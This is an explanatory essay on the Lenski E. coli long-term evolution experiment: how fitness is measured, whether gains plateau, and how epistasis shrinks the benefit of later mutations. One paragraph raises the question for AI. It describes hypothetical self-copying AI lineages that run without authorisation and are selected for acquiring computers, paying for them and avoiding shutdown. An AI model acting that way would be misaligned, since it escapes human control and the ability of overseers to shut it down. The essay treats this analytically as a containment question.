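# Diminishing returns in long-term evolution experiments, and whether self-copying AI lineages would plateau

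## How a long-term evolution experiment works

A long-term evolution experiment keeps populations of fast-breeding organisms under steady laboratory conditions for thousands of generations, so that biologists can measure heritable change as it happens. The longest is the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE), which the biologist Richard Lenski began at the University of California, Irvine, on 24 February 1988 with twelve flasks of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The bacteria soon grew much faster than their ancestor, and they have kept improving since, but ever more slowly. Whether such improvement ever stops is an old question in evolutionary biology, and it was one of the reasons for the experiment. In *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*, Lenski recalls asking at the outset, "does improvement continue indefinitely, or is some limit eventually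 reached?"

### Twelve flasks

Every day a lab member moves 0.1 millilitres of culture, 1% of the total, from each flask into 9.9 millilitres of fresh medium. The medium is a simple salt solution with a little glucose, which runs out before anything else does. The bacteria divide until the glucose is gone, then stop until the next transfer. To make up for the dilution, a population has to grow 100-fold, which takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings, and each doubling counts as one generation. By the end of the day a flask holds about 500 million cells, of which about 5 million found the next day's population. Biologists call such a sharp cut in numbers a bottleneck.

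Each of the twelve populations grew from a single cell, and the founding cells were genetically identical apart from one harmless marker. Any variant that has spread through a flask since then therefore began as a new mutation in that flask. The ancestral strain also lacks the viruses and loose rings of DNA that carry genes between bacteria in nature, so a cell inherits genes only from its mother cell. Lenski kept the glucose low to limit interactions between types of cell. In dense cultures, waste products build up and other types of cell can live on them. The success of each type then depends on how common it is, which makes fitness hard to measure. Low glucose only partly prevented this. Most of the populations have shown some interaction of this kind at some point, and one evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which is in the medium only to help the cells take up iron.

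Every 500 generations, or 75 days, Lenski's group mixes part of each culture with an antifreeze and stores it at −80 °C. The cells can grow again decades later. To compare generation 500 with generation 50,000, the group thaws both and grows them under the same conditions for at least one full day, so that any difference between them is hereditary and not an after-effect of freezing.

The harmless marker is the ability to use arabinose, a sugar that the flasks do not contain. Six populations descend from a strain that cannot use it, and six from a mutant of that strain that can. Before the experiment began, Lenski checked that the two strains grow equally well in its medium. On a certain kind of agar plate, the original strain forms red colonies and the mutant forms white ones, so researchers can mix one competitor of each type in a flask and later count how many of each there are.

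The experiment has moved three times. According to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action*, it left Irvine for Michigan State in 1992, stopped for six months during the 2020 pandemic, and went to the University of Texas at Austin in 2022, when Lenski handed it to Jeffrey Barrick, who had once worked in his laboratory. Barrick's group took it from 75,000 generations to 82,000, as Mauger (2025) reports in *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU*. Barrick then took a post at Michigan State and brought the experiment back. According to the LTEE's *Return of the coli*, the team restarted the populations there on 10 September 2025 at 82,000 generations and froze the 82,500-generation samples that November. Uninterrupted daily transfers since then would bring the total to roughly 85,000 by December 2026, though this is a calculated estimate and not a count reported by the laboratory.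 Some of the twelve populations have also fallen behind the official count. Barrick (2025) noted that in August 2024 one was 2,500 generations behind and another 500, because contamination had forced the team to restart them from older samples.

### Relative fitness

To find out how far a population has come, researchers put equal volumes of the evolved bacteria and the ancestor, in opposite colours, into one fresh flask. They spread a diluted sample on a plate straight away and another 24 hours later, count the red and white colonies, and work back to the number of cells. Relative fitness, W, is then the ratio of the two growth rates. Wiser and Lenski (2015), in *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli*, write it as

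W = ln(A_final / A_initial) / ln(B_final / B_initial)

where A is the number of evolved cells, B the number of ancestral cells and ln the natural logarithm. An ancestor competing against itself scores 1.

Suppose a competition starts with 2.5 million evolved cells and 2.5 million ancestral cells. A day later, the evolved cells have increased 175-fold to 437.5 million and the ancestral cells 25-fold to 62.5 million. The total is 500 million, which matches the flask's usual 100-fold daily growth. The natural logarithms of 175 and 25 are about 5.16 and 3.22, so W is 5.16 / 3.22, or about 1.60. Counting in doublings (7.45 and 4.64) gives the same ratio because the base of the logarithm cancels out.

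A W of 1.60 means that the evolved strain doubled 60% more times than its competitor, not that it had 60% more offspring. Because doublings compound, it went from half of the cells in the flask to seven-eighths of them in one day. Theorists mostly use the selection coefficient, s, instead. *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, defines fitness as the factor by which the ratio of mutant to original cells multiplies in each generation, and s as that factor minus one. In the example, the ratio rises from 1 to 7 over 6.64 generations, a factor of about 1.34 per generation, so s is about 0.34, while W − 1 is 0.60. Figures from different papers therefore often need converting before they can be compared.

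Researchers compete the strains in the same flask rather than timing each one's growth alone because a competition covers the whole daily cycle, including the delay before growth begins and the period when glucose runs low. A badly washed flask also handicaps both strains equally. However, the fitter the evolved strain, the fewer ancestral colonies there are to count at the end, which makes the denominator of the fitness ratio small and uncertain. Wiser and Lenski ran 480 competitions to test two possible solutions, starting with four parts ancestor to one part evolved strain or replacing the ancestor with an opponent from generation 5,000. All the methods gave practically the same average fitness, and neither alternative was more precise than the original.

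A subtler problem with W is that the ancestor's growth in the shared flask depends on its opponent. Evolved LTEE strains make fewer cells from the same glucose than the ancestor does. When they use up the sugar, the ancestor gets fewer doublings, the denominator falls, and W can rise even though the evolved strain has gained nothing on the ancestor. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, compared W with the difference between the two logarithms over one day (5.16 − 3.22 in the example), which avoids this problem. In a case they simulated, the daily difference levels off while W keeps climbing, which could mislead anyone looking for a plateau. When they recalculated the real LTEE data both ways, the long-term trend was the same, but the ranking of the twelve populations differed at almost every time point. W is therefore a sound guide to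 whether fitness in the LTEE is still rising, but a less certain guide to how the populations rank.

Measuring fitness against the ancestor also assumes that if strain C beats B and B beats A, C will beat A. This does not always hold. Lenski cites a 1983 yeast experiment in which one strain displaced the ancestor and a later strain displaced that one, yet the later strain lost when it competed directly against the ancestor. In the LTEE, de Visser and Lenski tested the assumption on one population by competing 21 samples from different generations against the ancestor and four intermediate strains, and the results fitted a single scale of fitness.

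### Mutation, selection and fixation

A mutation is a change in a cell's DNA, often a copying error, that the cell passes on to its descendants. Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful. Luria and Delbrück showed this in 1943 by finding that some bacteria from a forerunner of the LTEE's strain were resistant to a virus before they were exposed to it. Many mutations make no difference to growth, many others do harm, and a few help.

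Natural selection is the non-random part of the process. Cells with a helpful mutation leave more descendants, so their share of the population grows. If the selection coefficient is s, the ratio of mutants to other cells grows by a factor of (1 + s) each generation. If nothing interferes, a single mutant with an s of 0.10 among the 5 million cells that start a day needs about 160 generations, or a little over three weeks of transfers, for its descendants to make up half the flask. With an s of 0.01, it needs about 1,550 generations, or nearly eight months.

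The daily transfer leaves behind 99 of every 100 cells at random. A mutant that arises in the last hour of growth and exists as a single cell therefore has a 1% chance of reaching the next flask, however good its mutation. Biologists call changes caused by this kind of chance genetic drift. Drift matters most for rare types and in small populations.

A mutation reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it, and its spread to that point is called a selective sweep. The laboratory in Texas observed what looks like one. Alexa Morton, who ran the daily transfers there, described on the LTEE (2025) website how a population that should have formed only white colonies produced a single red one among a hundred or so at generation 80,000. At 80,500 about half were red, and at 80,767 all 54 colonies Morton counted were red. Sequencing of colonies from generation 80,500 ruled out contamination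 by showing that a mutation had exactly reversed the marker Lenski introduced before the experiment began. The marker has no effect on growth in these flasks, so the reversal must have spread because it was in the same genome as another mutation that did help. Geneticists call this hitchhiking, and it means that a mutation can reach fixation without ever having been useful.

Hitchhiking is so common in the LTEE because the bacteria have no sex. If one cell acquires helpful mutation A and another acquires helpful mutation B, no descendant can inherit both by combining the two genomes. The two lineages compete instead, and the loser's helpful mutation is lost when that lineage dies out. This competition, called clonal interference, favours mutations with large benefits, since those with small benefits tend to be outcompeted before they become common. It also means that many of the improvements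 that arise in a flask are lost. Lenski therefore argues that the supply of new mutations does not limit the speed of adaptation in large asexual populations, and that dosing the bacteria with mutagens would have done little to speed it up.

### What the next mutation can do

Whether a population keeps improving depends on which helpful mutations are still available. The distribution of fitness effects describes how large the benefits and harms of all the possible next mutations are, and how common each size is. For a particular strain, it can be pictured as a bar chart with a tall cluster of bars around zero, a long tail of harmful mutations on one side and a short tail of helpful ones on the other. Each time a mutation fixes, the distribution changes, and the helpful tail may lose its largest member. Adaptation slows down as the helpful tail gets shorter and stops if it disappears.

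The chart can also change because of epistasis, which means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. Suppose one mutation alone raises W from 1.00 to 1.10 and another alone raises it from 1.00 to 1.08. If they acted independently, a cell with both would have a W of about 1.19 (1.10 × 1.08). If its W is instead 1.14, each mutation raises W by less when the other is present. Diminishing-returns epistasis is the pattern in which beneficial mutations generally help less the fitter their carrier already is. It is one candidate explanation for the slowing curve.

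The choice of measure also matters here. Fink and Manhart simulated a cell with two mutations that each shorten the delay before growth begins. The two benefits added up when measured as a difference per day, but when measured as W, the combined benefit was greater than the sum of the separate ones. Some of the epistasis in published data may therefore come from the formula rather than the biology, which is a reason to seek evidence of diminishing returns from more than one kind of experiment.

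Biologists often combine these ideas in a fitness landscape. Every possible genome is a point on a map, neighbouring points differ by one mutation, and the height of the ground is fitness. Selection moves a population uphill. On a landscape with one smooth hill, the population would climb to the summit and stay there. If there are many peaks with valleys between them, it may end up on a low one, because every single mutation from there lowers fitness and it would have to pass through worse genomes to reach a higher peak. Epistasis makes the landscape rugged, because without it a helpful mutation would help in every genome and there would be only one peak.

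Researchers can map only small pieces of a bacterium's landscape, because the number of possible genomes is far too large. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026), in *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, studied three proteins that switch *E. coli* genes on and off. For each protein, they measured how strongly 30,000 different DNA sequences regulated a gene that makes the cell glow. Height on their maps represents the strength of regulation, not fitness. All three maps had thousands of peaks, most of them low, but series of small improving steps led to the rare high peaks more often than chance would predict. A rugged landscape therefore need not trap a population early, at least on the scale of a short stretch of DNA. The landscape picture also depends on the landscape staying fixed. The LTEE comes close to this by keeping the medium constant,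 but the other cells in the flask are also part of the environment, and they evolve.

These processes can happen in anything that copies itself, as long as the copies inherit differences and those differences affect which copies last, so the question now comes up for artificial intelligence. A rogue AI lineage is a line of AI agents that copy themselves and keep running without human authorisation. The copies might differ in their model weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves) or in their scaffold (the prompts, tools, memory and code that turn the model into an agent). If some versions were better at finding computers to run on, paying for them or avoiding shutdown, those versions would become more common, even if nobody intended it. A lineage that kept improving would get harder to contain the longer it ran, whereas one that soon levelled off would stay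 about as hard to contain as when people first noticed it. Bacteria provide a record of more than 80,000 generations of copying, variation and selection, with most of the intermediate stages still stored in a freezer. This record can't settle which outcome is more likely for AI, partly because an AI agent might choose its own changes with some idea of what they will do.

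## Competition against the ancestor: does fitness level off?

Over the first 20,000 generations of the LTEE, fitness seemed to be approaching a plateau. Averaged over the twelve populations, W reached 1.48 by generation 5,000, 1.62 by 10,000, 1.69 by 15,000 and 1.72 by 20,000, so each block of 5,000 generations added at most half as much as the one before. In *Long-term experimental evolution in Escherichia coli. XI*, de Visser and Lenski (2002) found that a curve with a fixed ceiling fitted these averages very well. In later measurements, out to generation 60,000, fitness exceeded the ceilings that such early curves implied. It is harder to tell whether there is a ceiling at all, because a population that improves forever at a shrinking rate can look the same, for a very long time, as one approaching a distant limit.

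### Is the slowdown real?

All of these figures come from competitions against the ancestor, so the apparent slowdown could be an artifact of the method. Bacteria from generation 20,000 might beat those from generation 15,000 by as much as the generation-5,000 bacteria beat the ancestor, without that new advantage appearing in competition with the ancestor. Fitness would then not be transitive, since transitivity requires the W of C against A to equal the W of C against B multiplied by the W of B against A.

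De Visser and Lenski calculated the W that each possibility predicts for the 20,000-generation bacteria competing against the 15,000-generation bacteria. If fitness is transitive, W should be 1.72 / 1.69, or about 1.02. If adaptation had never slowed, it should be 1.48, the same as in the first 5,000 generations. Four steps of that size multiply to about 4.8, so competition against the ancestor would be missing most of the improvement.

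They tested this on Ara−1, one of the six populations that cannot use arabinose, with three repeats of every pairing between its 21 samples and five opponents, or 315 competitions. If fitness is transitive, a fitter opponent should lower every sample's score by the same proportion, giving five parallel curves on a logarithmic scale. The curves were nearly parallel, and the ages of the sample and the opponent together accounted for more than 93% of the variation in the results. Their interaction, which would reflect any form of non-transitivity, accounted for less than 2%, no more than chance would produce. Leaving out everything before generation 5,000, when fast gains might have hidden later non-transitivity, did not change the conclusion. The gains over four successive 5,000-generation steps also added up to roughly the total measured against the ancestor, far below what a constant rate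 would have produced.

The test covers one population. De Visser and Lenski claimed that non-transitivity is absent or much too weak to explain so large a slowdown. They did not claim that the other populations are free of such effects, and one of those contains two types of cell that each do better when rare. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* reports a case of non-transitivity along a single line of descent, but describes such reports as rare and disputes the best-known one, the 1983 yeast experiment that Lenski cites. That experiment supposedly contained four complete sweeps in 245 generations, but even the strongest known mutations would each need about 150 generations to sweep. Its strains were probably contemporaries from competing lineages rather than an ancestor and its descendants.

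### Two curves

If the slowdown is real, its shape might show where it leads. Biologists have mostly compared two formulas, each with two adjustable numbers. The hyperbolic model is

W = 1 + at / (t + b)

where t is time in generations. Fitness approaches a ceiling of 1 + a, and b is the generation by which half of the eventual gain has arrived. The power-law model is

W = (bt + 1)^a

where b sets how early the slowdown begins and a sets how steeply fitness climbs after that. The letters are the same but the numbers are unrelated. With a between 0 and 1, this curve flattens for ever and has no ceiling.

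Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations*, fitted the hyperbola and the power law to new competitions between the ancestor and all twelve populations, at up to 41 time points over 50,000 generations. The correlation with the measured averages was 0.969 for the hyperbola and 0.986 for the power law. Both are high because almost any curve that rises quickly and then slowly will follow such data. They then compared the two curves using the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The resulting odds were about 30 million to one in favour of the power law.

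Those odds probably overstate the case. A population that happens to get a large mutation early may stay ahead for thousands of generations, so the 41 points on its curve are not independent of one another. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (Good and Desai, 2014) allowed for this by simulating the evolving populations, with random mutations and clonal interference, and comparing the simulated curves with the real ones. The study used only the six populations with complete records and ordinary mutation rates. A model that produces a hyperbola still fitted badly. Fewer than one in a thousand simulated runs would differ from the model's predictions as much as the real data did.

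Forecasting is a harder test than fitting because the curve can't be adjusted to match the later data. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted both curves to the first 20,000 generations alone and used them to predict the remaining 30,000. The hyperbola fit the early data well but underestimated later fitness, while the power law's predictions came close. In slides for a 2017 talk, Lenski reported that the power law can predict fitness out to 50,000 generations from the first 5,000 alone. Wiser (2015), in *An Analysis of Fitness in Long-Term Asexual Evolution Experiments*, reports that the populations "routinely exceeded" the ceilings calculated from hyperbolas fitted to earlier data.

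The 2013 team also looked for late improvement without relying on any curve. Between generations 40,000 and 50,000, mean fitness rose by 3.0%.

### Another 10,000 generations

Two years later, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) extended the record to generation 60,000 in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*. Precision was the main obstacle. Good and Desai put the error on a typical measurement in the 2013 data at about 3% per population, while the power law predicted a gain of only about 2% over 10,000 generations. To improve precision, the team ran many competitions. Twenty of them each ran a block of 27 and Wiser ran another 22 blocks, for a total of 1,134, of which 1,113 remained after they removed failures and extreme outliers. They also replaced the ancestor with a cell line from generation 40,000 of another population, Ara−5. This competitor was so well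 matched that neither side disappeared quickly, so each competition could run for three days instead of one, which gave small differences time to build up.

They measured nine populations at generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. In all nine, average fitness rose from each point to the next, which had less than a one in ten million probability of happening by chance. The table compares the average gains with forecasts from the curves the 2013 team fitted to the first 50,000 generations.

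| Generations | Hyperbolic forecast | Power-law forecast | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

The hyperbola failed clearly in every row. With a = 0.7007 and b = 4,431, it put W at 1.63 at generation 40,000 and the ceiling at 1.70. Fitness could therefore only ever improve by another 4.3%, but the populations gained 5.1% in 20,000 generations. With only nine populations, the margin of error on the 5.1% is about plus or minus one percentage point, so this alone would not prove that they had exceeded the ceiling. It does mean that fitness can keep rising only if the ceiling is higher than the formula predicted.

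The power law predicted the gains better but still underestimated them, and the shortfall over the full 20,000 generations was slightly larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.035). It also predicted that the second gain would be about 0.4 percentage points smaller than the first, but the measured gain was about 0.3 points larger. The populations varied too much for that difference to be meaningful. Still, Lenski and colleagues point out that if these data justified replacing the power law, the replacement would be a curve that slows down less.

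Using a new opponent meant relying on transitivity again, this time across all nine populations and 60,000 generations. Lenski and colleagues used each population's power-law curve, which came from competitions against the ancestor, to predict how it would perform against the Ara−5 line. The predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.82. Four populations did better than predicted and five did worse, so there was no sign of a consistent bias.

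### How slow growth without a limit is

The power law best fits the first 50,000 generations with a = 0.0950 and b = 0.00515. At generation 50,000, bt is 257.5, so W is 258.5^0.095, or about 1.70. Once bt is much larger than 1, the "+ 1" hardly matters, and making t ten times larger multiplies W by 10^0.095, or about 1.24. *Generative models versus underlying symmetries to explain biological pattern* (2014) expresses the same rule as a proportional gain per generation that approaches a / t. This gain is therefore about ten times smaller when the experiment has run ten times as long.

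| Generations | Time at the LTEE's pace | W, power law | W, hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.5 months | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| 5,000 | 2 years | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 50,000 | 21 years | 1.70 | 1.64 |
| 500,000 | 206 years | 2.11 | 1.69 |
| 5 million | 2,060 years | 2.62 | 1.70 |
| 2.5 billion | 1 million years | 4.74 | 1.70 |

The two curves agree at generation 5,000 and are still only 0.06 apart at 50,000, which is why it took so many competitions to separate them. They diverge after that, but over centuries. Under the power law, a laboratory that started from the 50,000-generation bacteria would have to keep transferring them for about 185 years to see W rise from 1.70 to 2.11. By then, another 10,000 generations would increase fitness by only about 0.2%. The 2015 study, with more than 1,100 competitions, measured the average gain over such an interval with a standard error of about 0.5 percentage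 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish those bacteria from a population that had stopped improving. Although fitness has no upper limit under the power law, it would eventually be practically flat on any timescale that a laboratory could use.

The last row is the 2013 team's extrapolation to 50,000 squared generations. They made it to check whether a curve without a ceiling would soon predict implausibly fast-growing bacteria, and it does not. In his slides, Lenski converts the published fitness of 4.7 into a doubling time of about 23 minutes, which is very fast for growth in a simple salt solution but similar to *E. coli*'s doubling time in a rich broth.

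But that reassurance depends heavily on the formula. In an appendix, Fink and Manhart fitted a slightly different power law to the same measurements, using W − 1 instead of W, and got W − 1 = (0.000007t)^0.30. At generation 50,000 this gives a W of about 1.73, close to the original formula's value. At 2.5 billion generations it gives about 20, which is hard to reconcile with how fast any real cell can divide. The measurements support the power law over tens of thousands of generations, but they barely constrain the 2.5-billion-generation figure at the bottom of the table.

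### What the fits leave open

The case for the power law is also weaker in single populations than in the average. In the 2013 study, the data strongly favoured it over the hyperbola in only six of the twelve populations. Three populations have incomplete records because two stopped forming colonies that researchers could count reliably and one began to eat citrate, which makes the standard competition meaningless. According to Fink and Manhart, usable measurements for these three end at generations 4,000, 30,000 and 32,000. The late part of the average curve therefore describes only the other nine, and these assays can't show how the missing three would have changed it.

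Those nine populations gained between 2.5% and 7.6% in fitness from generation 40,000 to 60,000, and the variation was essentially the same when Lenski and colleagues left out the three populations whose mutation rates had risen. The smallest gain was in Ara+1, which already had the lowest fitness. If benefits shrink simply because fitness is high, the least fit population should have had the most room to improve. Lenski and colleagues infer that Ara+1 has moved into a part of the fitness landscape with fewer or smaller improvements within reach. It gained only 0.2% in the last 10,000 generations, which is indistinguishable from zero, so one lineage can come close to stalling while the average of its sister lineages keeps rising.

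A bigger gap in the argument is that rejecting the hyperbola, which levels off abruptly, doesn't rule out the many curves that approach a ceiling more gradually. *Evolution and extinction dynamics in rugged fitness landscapes*, a theoretical paper from the 1990s, had already shown that fitness in one LTEE population rose roughly with the logarithm of time, and Good and Desai found that a logarithmic curve fits the 50,000-generation data well. That curve is closely related to the power law (taking logarithms of the power law gives ln W = a ln(bt + 1)) and has no ceiling either. But *Record dynamics of evolving metastable systems* (2020), which finds the same logarithmic trend, points out that the trend cannot continue forever, and that a bounded curve can look logarithmic for a very long time before it levels off.

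In Good and Desai's "finite sites" model, the genome has a fixed set of possible helpful mutations, each of which can be used only once, so fitness reaches a maximum when they run out. If a few of these mutations have large benefits and a great many have small ones, in the right proportions, the model reproduces the LTEE's fitness curve, because the population is still far from using them all after 50,000 generations. The simplest version of the model fails because it predicts the wrong number of mutations over time. However, models with and without a fitness limit can explain the competition results equally well.

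Even the continued slowing is difficult to demonstrate after the early rapid gains. In the six populations that Good and Desai studied, nearly two-thirds of the total gain came in the first 5,000 generations. When they excluded the first 10,000 generations, a straight line fit the remaining 40,000 almost as well as the logarithmic curve did. Its slope was about 0.2% per 1,000 generations, in a measure of fitness close to the selection coefficient. That trend can't continue indefinitely, because it would require impossible growth within a few million generations. But the fit shows how little curvature there is in the later data, and any forecast of a plateau or of endless slowing depends on that curvature.

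Fitness must have some limit, because a cell needs time to copy its DNA and build its proteins, and a flask holds only so much glucose. But the competitions show that mean fitness was still rising at generation 60,000, in conditions that had hardly changed since 1988, which rules out the low, early plateau that the hyperbola implied. The LTEE website describes the increase as lasting "forever", with the qualification "or at least for a very long time".

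### Does the result depend on how fitness is calculated?

W measures advantage per generation of the ancestor, and it can keep rising after the advantage per daily cycle has levelled off. The apparent lack of a plateau might therefore have come from the formula. Fink and Manhart checked this by recalculating fitness from the 2013 competitions, 922 of which had complete counts. eLife published the final version of their paper in November 2026.

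The power law fit better than the hyperbola on both measures. It also fit better when they first averaged the populations at each time point, in case the three incomplete records had distorted the fit. The margin was narrower than the original figures suggest, because Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted their curves to the populations' individual data but calculated the correlations against the averages, and averaging removes much of the scatter. With the scatter left in, the correlations for W fall to 0.837 for the power law and 0.826 for the hyperbola. The difference is small, so the forecasting tests are the better reason to prefer the power law.

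The ranking of the populations is less certain. The two measures differ on which population is fittest overall, and at generation 4,000 they differ on the top six. When Fink and Manhart ranked all the competitions together, one competition ranked 261 places lower on the per-generation measure than on the per-cycle measure. The discrepancy should be smaller in the 2015 assays, where the opponent was an evolved strain and the fitness differences were small, but Fink and Manhart did not reanalyse those.

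The choice of measure also affects whether two mutations seem to interact. Two mutations that shorten the delay before growth appear to interact when fitness is measured as W, but not when the advantage is counted per day. Fink and Manhart's simulations gave the opposite result for mutations that speed up division. Those mutations help in every generation, so the advantages of two of them add up when counted per generation, but the two appear to interact when the advantage is counted per day. The measures can disagree in this way when competitions start with equal numbers of mutant and ancestor, as the LTEE's are meant to. When the mutant starts as 1% of the mixture, the two measures agree on which pairs interact, because so few mutant cells hardly change how much the ancestor grows.

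## Moving mutations between strains: how benefits shrink as fitness rises

Competitions against the ancestor show that fitness gains get smaller, but they don't show why. Populations may use up the most beneficial mutations first, leaving weaker ones. Or the same mutation may raise fitness less in a fit strain than in an unfit one, which is called diminishing-returns epistasis. To tell these apart, researchers move mutations from the lineage where they arose into strains of different fitness and measure how much each mutation changes fitness in each strain.

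### The first five mutations in one flask

The simplest design uses two mutations, A and B, and four strains: the ancestor, one with A, one with B, and one with both. Researchers compare the double mutant's W with the product of the single mutants' W values, which is the result expected if the mutations act independently. Some studies add the separate benefits instead, which gives nearly the same answer when the benefits are small. A double mutant below the expected value shows negative epistasis, and one above it shows positive epistasis, although the classification can depend on how fitness is measured. Each extra mutation doubles the number of strains to build.

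Khan and colleagues (2011), in *Negative epistasis between beneficial mutations in an evolving bacterial population*, built all 32 combinations of the first five mutations to fix in one LTEE population. Combinations with larger expected benefits tended to have more negative epistasis. Flynn, Cooper and colleagues (2013), in *The Environment Affects Epistatic Interactions to Alter the Topology of an Empirical Fitness Landscape*, used the same strains and compiled the fitness gain from each mutation, both alone and as the mutations accumulated.

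| Mutation, in order of fixation | What it affects | Gain alone | Total gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *rbs* | use of the sugar ribose (lost) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| *topA* | how tightly the DNA coils | 13.3% | 15% |
| *spoT* | response to starvation | 9.4% | 25% |
| *glmUS* | building of the cell wall | about 5% | 30% |
| *pykF* | an enzyme in sugar metabolism (lost) | 0% | 35% |

If the separate effects of the five mutations multiplied, the strain with all five would have a W of about 1.32. Its W is 1.35 in the table, which draws on several studies, and 1.30 ± 0.06 in a direct competition that Flynn and colleagues ran. The full set therefore shows no clear shortfall, and neither did the average over all combinations. The evidence for diminishing returns is the trend across combinations. One of the five mutations went against that trend and helped more in fitter strains. The *pykF* mutation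 fits that description, since it had no measurable effect in the ancestor but raised the fitness advantage of the strain with the other four from 30% to 35%.

Khan and colleagues rarely saw sign epistasis, in which a mutation helps in one genome and harms in another. A population could acquire the five mutations in 120 different orders, and in 86 of them every step raised fitness. Flynn and colleagues repeated the measurements with guanazole, a growth inhibitor, added to the medium. Benefits still diminished as expected fitness rose, but every step raised fitness in only two of the orders.

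### A shortfall with a known cause

In *Diminishing Returns Epistasis Among Beneficial Mutations Decelerates Adaptation*, Chou, Chiu and colleagues (2011) traced the shortfall in another bacterium, *Methylobacterium extorquens*, to a particular problem in the cell. They started with a strain whose pathway for processing formaldehyde, a step in growing on methanol, had been replaced with one from a different species. The strain grew on methanol at a third of the normal rate. Over 600 generations, eight populations of it gained an average of 66.8% in fitness.

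The fittest evolved strain had a W of 1.94 and nine mutations. Chou and colleagues treated three of the mutations individually and the other six as a group, which made four units and 16 combinations. Each unit alone raised the ancestor's fitness by between 10% and 51%. All four helped in every combination, but three helped less in fitter strains. The exception, a mutation affecting the gene *pntAB*, gave about the same proportional benefit in every strain.

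The engineered cells made too much of the foreign enzymes, which wasted energy and left some cells bent, branched or too long. The three units with diminishing benefits reduced these deformities, but the *pntAB* mutation did not. Chou and colleagues therefore wrote fitness as a benefit minus a cost. They estimated the ancestor's cost at 0.141 by making normal cells carry the foreign pathway, which those cells did not need. Because the ancestor's fitness is 1, its benefit must be 1.141.

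Suppose two mutations each cut the cost to a third and do nothing else. With one of them, the cost is 0.047 and W is 1.141 − 0.047, or 1.094. With both, the cost is about 0.016 and W is about 1.125, whereas independent effects would give 1.094 × 1.094, or about 1.197. The second mutation adds only 2.9% to the fitness of a strain that already has the first, compared with 9.4% in the ancestor. The effect of a mutation that raised the benefit by a tenth would shrink much less, from 11.4% in the ancestor to 10.1% in the strain with both cost-cutting mutations.

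This model explained 97% of the variation in fitness among the strains, compared with 64% for simple multiplication. In the model, mutations that only reduce this cost can never raise W above 1.141, however many there are.

### Fitness as a predictor

If benefits shrink with fitness, unfit strains should adapt faster than fit ones even when the same mutations are open to both. Sergey Kryazhimskiy and colleagues tested this by founding new populations from 64 closely related yeast strains. In a 2013 talk at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP), a year before the study appeared, Kryazhimskiy reported that a founder's initial fitness strongly predicted how fast its descendants adapted. The founder's identity had no detectable influence on which mutations they acquired. The team sequenced 104 evolved clones, then rebuilt combinations of their mutations and found that the same mutation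 had a consistently smaller effect in a fitter strain. Descendants of fitter founders acquired the same kinds of mutation but benefited less from them, so a shortage of good mutations would not explain their slower adaptation.

*Adaptation of the yeast gene knockout collection is near-perfectly predicted by fitness* describes a similar result in yeast strains that each lack one gene. Three types of mutation account for almost all of normal yeast's adaptation to arsenite, a poison. The researchers bred two of them into 464 of these strains to measure how their benefits varied. But fitness is not always such a good predictor. In *Modular epistasis and the compensatory evolution of gene deletion mutants*, 740 populations evolved for 500 generations from 37 founders, each also missing a gene. Less fit founders generally gained more, but some founders of similar fitness adapted at consistently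 different rates. *Epistasis and evolution* (Johnson, Reddy and Desai, 2023) attributes part of the difference to which system in the cell the missing gene belonged to.

Harmful mutations show a related pattern. In 2019, Milo Johnson and colleagues crossed two distantly related yeast strains and put hundreds of insertions, pieces of extra DNA that usually disable a gene, into their offspring. The average insertion did more harm in fitter offspring, and the insertions' effects varied more. Biologists call this increasing-costs epistasis. Damage to a slow-growing cell may matter little if something else already limits its growth. For instance, when DNA copying is the slowest step, a cell can build its wall slowly without delaying its growth, but once a mutation speeds up the copying, slow wall-building does delay it.

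By the same reasoning, a mutation that speeds up wall-building should become more valuable in fitter cells, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. Johnson and Desai (2022), in *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations*, suggest why returns could diminish anyway. Most of the helpful mutations in laboratory evolution break genes, and they are concentrated in a few systems where breaking one gene has the same effect as breaking another. For example, yeast that lacks a working copy of one adenine-making gene builds up a toxic intermediate. Disabling an earlier step in that pathway clearly helps, but disabling a second earlier step adds no further benefit.

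### Insertions throughout the genome

Five mutations, or even a few hundred, are a small sample of those possible in a genome. In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024) disrupted more than 78% of the genes in LTEE strains using a transposon, a piece of DNA that inserts itself at many different positions. They grew more than 100,000 insertion mutants together in the LTEE's medium and used DNA sequencing to track which became more common. This gave them the distribution of fitness effects for insertions in each strain.

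In the population Ara+2, the share of insertions that were beneficial fell from 6.8% in the ancestor to 4.3% at generation 2,000 and 3.2% at generation 15,000. The harmful share changed little, at 20.5%, 21.0% and 19.6%. A second population, Ara−1, gave similar results. In a separate, coarser comparison, the share of insertions with a selection coefficient above 0.03 was 0.9% in the ancestors and 0.5% in strains from ten populations at generation 50,000. The average effect of an insertion showed no consistent change, unlike in crossed yeast, where mutations were more harmful in fitter strains.

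The helpful share of insertions declined, but the set of helpful insertions changed much more. Of the insertions that helped the Ara+2 ancestor, only 5.9% still helped at generation 2,000, while 76.9% had become neutral and 17.2% harmful. About nine in ten of the insertions that helped at generation 2,000 would have been neutral or harmful in the ancestor. Errors in measuring effects close to zero would produce some apparent turnover, but Couce and colleagues found that the pattern persisted when they allowed for this.

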